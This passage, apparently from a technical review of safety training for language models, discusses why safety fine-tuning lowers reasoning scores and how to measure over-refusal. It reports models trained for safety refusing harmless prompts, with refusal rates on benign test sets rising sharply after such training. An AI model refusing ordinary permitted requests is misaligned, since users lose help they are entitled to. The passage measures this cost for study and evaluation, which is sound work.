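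Young suggests that reasoning loses more than other skills because it shares more of the model's internal machinery with safety. Nobody has measured this overlap in the models Huang and colleagues tested, and the repeated refusal sentence could explain the same losses. The theory also relies on linear directions and assumes that training changes the model only slightly. A run that halves a MATH-500 score probably violates the second assumption.

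To test the theory, researchers would need to estimate the directions before training. They could find the safety direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and each skill direction from the gradient of a smooth measure of that skill. They would then use the sign of the cosine between the safety direction and each skill direction to predict which scores will rise or fall. After training, they would compare those predictions with the actual scores, leaving out losses caused by refusals. Young also predicts that accidental overlap shrinks as models get wider, so the test should cover several sizes of the same model. Mou and colleagues' overlap measurements don't test the theory, because they compare directions in the weights, not in the activations.

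### Refusals of harmless questions

If a model would answer a share $p$ of a benchmark's questions correctly but refuses a random share $q$ of them, its score falls by $pq$. A model that would score 80 percent on MMLU loses 1.6 points if it refuses 2 percent of the questions, a drop the paired test would easily detect.

Models tend to refuse questions that resemble harmful requests. Capability benchmarks contain few such questions, and GSM8K contains almost none. MMLU's virology and computer security questions make up about 2 percent of the test, so a model that refused a quarter of them would lose only about 0.4 points.

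A capability suite can miss a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts. With Sun, Liu and colleagues' own method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on the five capability tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, but its refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts designed to look harmful rose from 4.7 to 47.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the refusal rate to 22.3 percent, while the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 99.0 to 96.1 percent.

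A safety run therefore needs a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the capability suite. A common choice is XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Testing should begin at the first checkpoint, because over-refusal can start very early. In Xie and colleagues' tests, training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused from 0 to 48.2 percent.

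The developer also has to test the model on harmful prompts at the same checkpoints, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on SafeChain refused only 2 percent of the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 59 percent of the harmful ones.

Prompts designed to look harmful are refused more often than ordinary users' requests, so a sample of everyday conversations is useful too. In the OpenAI experiment, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat and from 0.7 to 8.5 percent on a set of medical questions. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect the medical increase. An 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in everyday chat requires about 1,800 conversations per model, using an unpaired, one-sided test at the 5 percent level.
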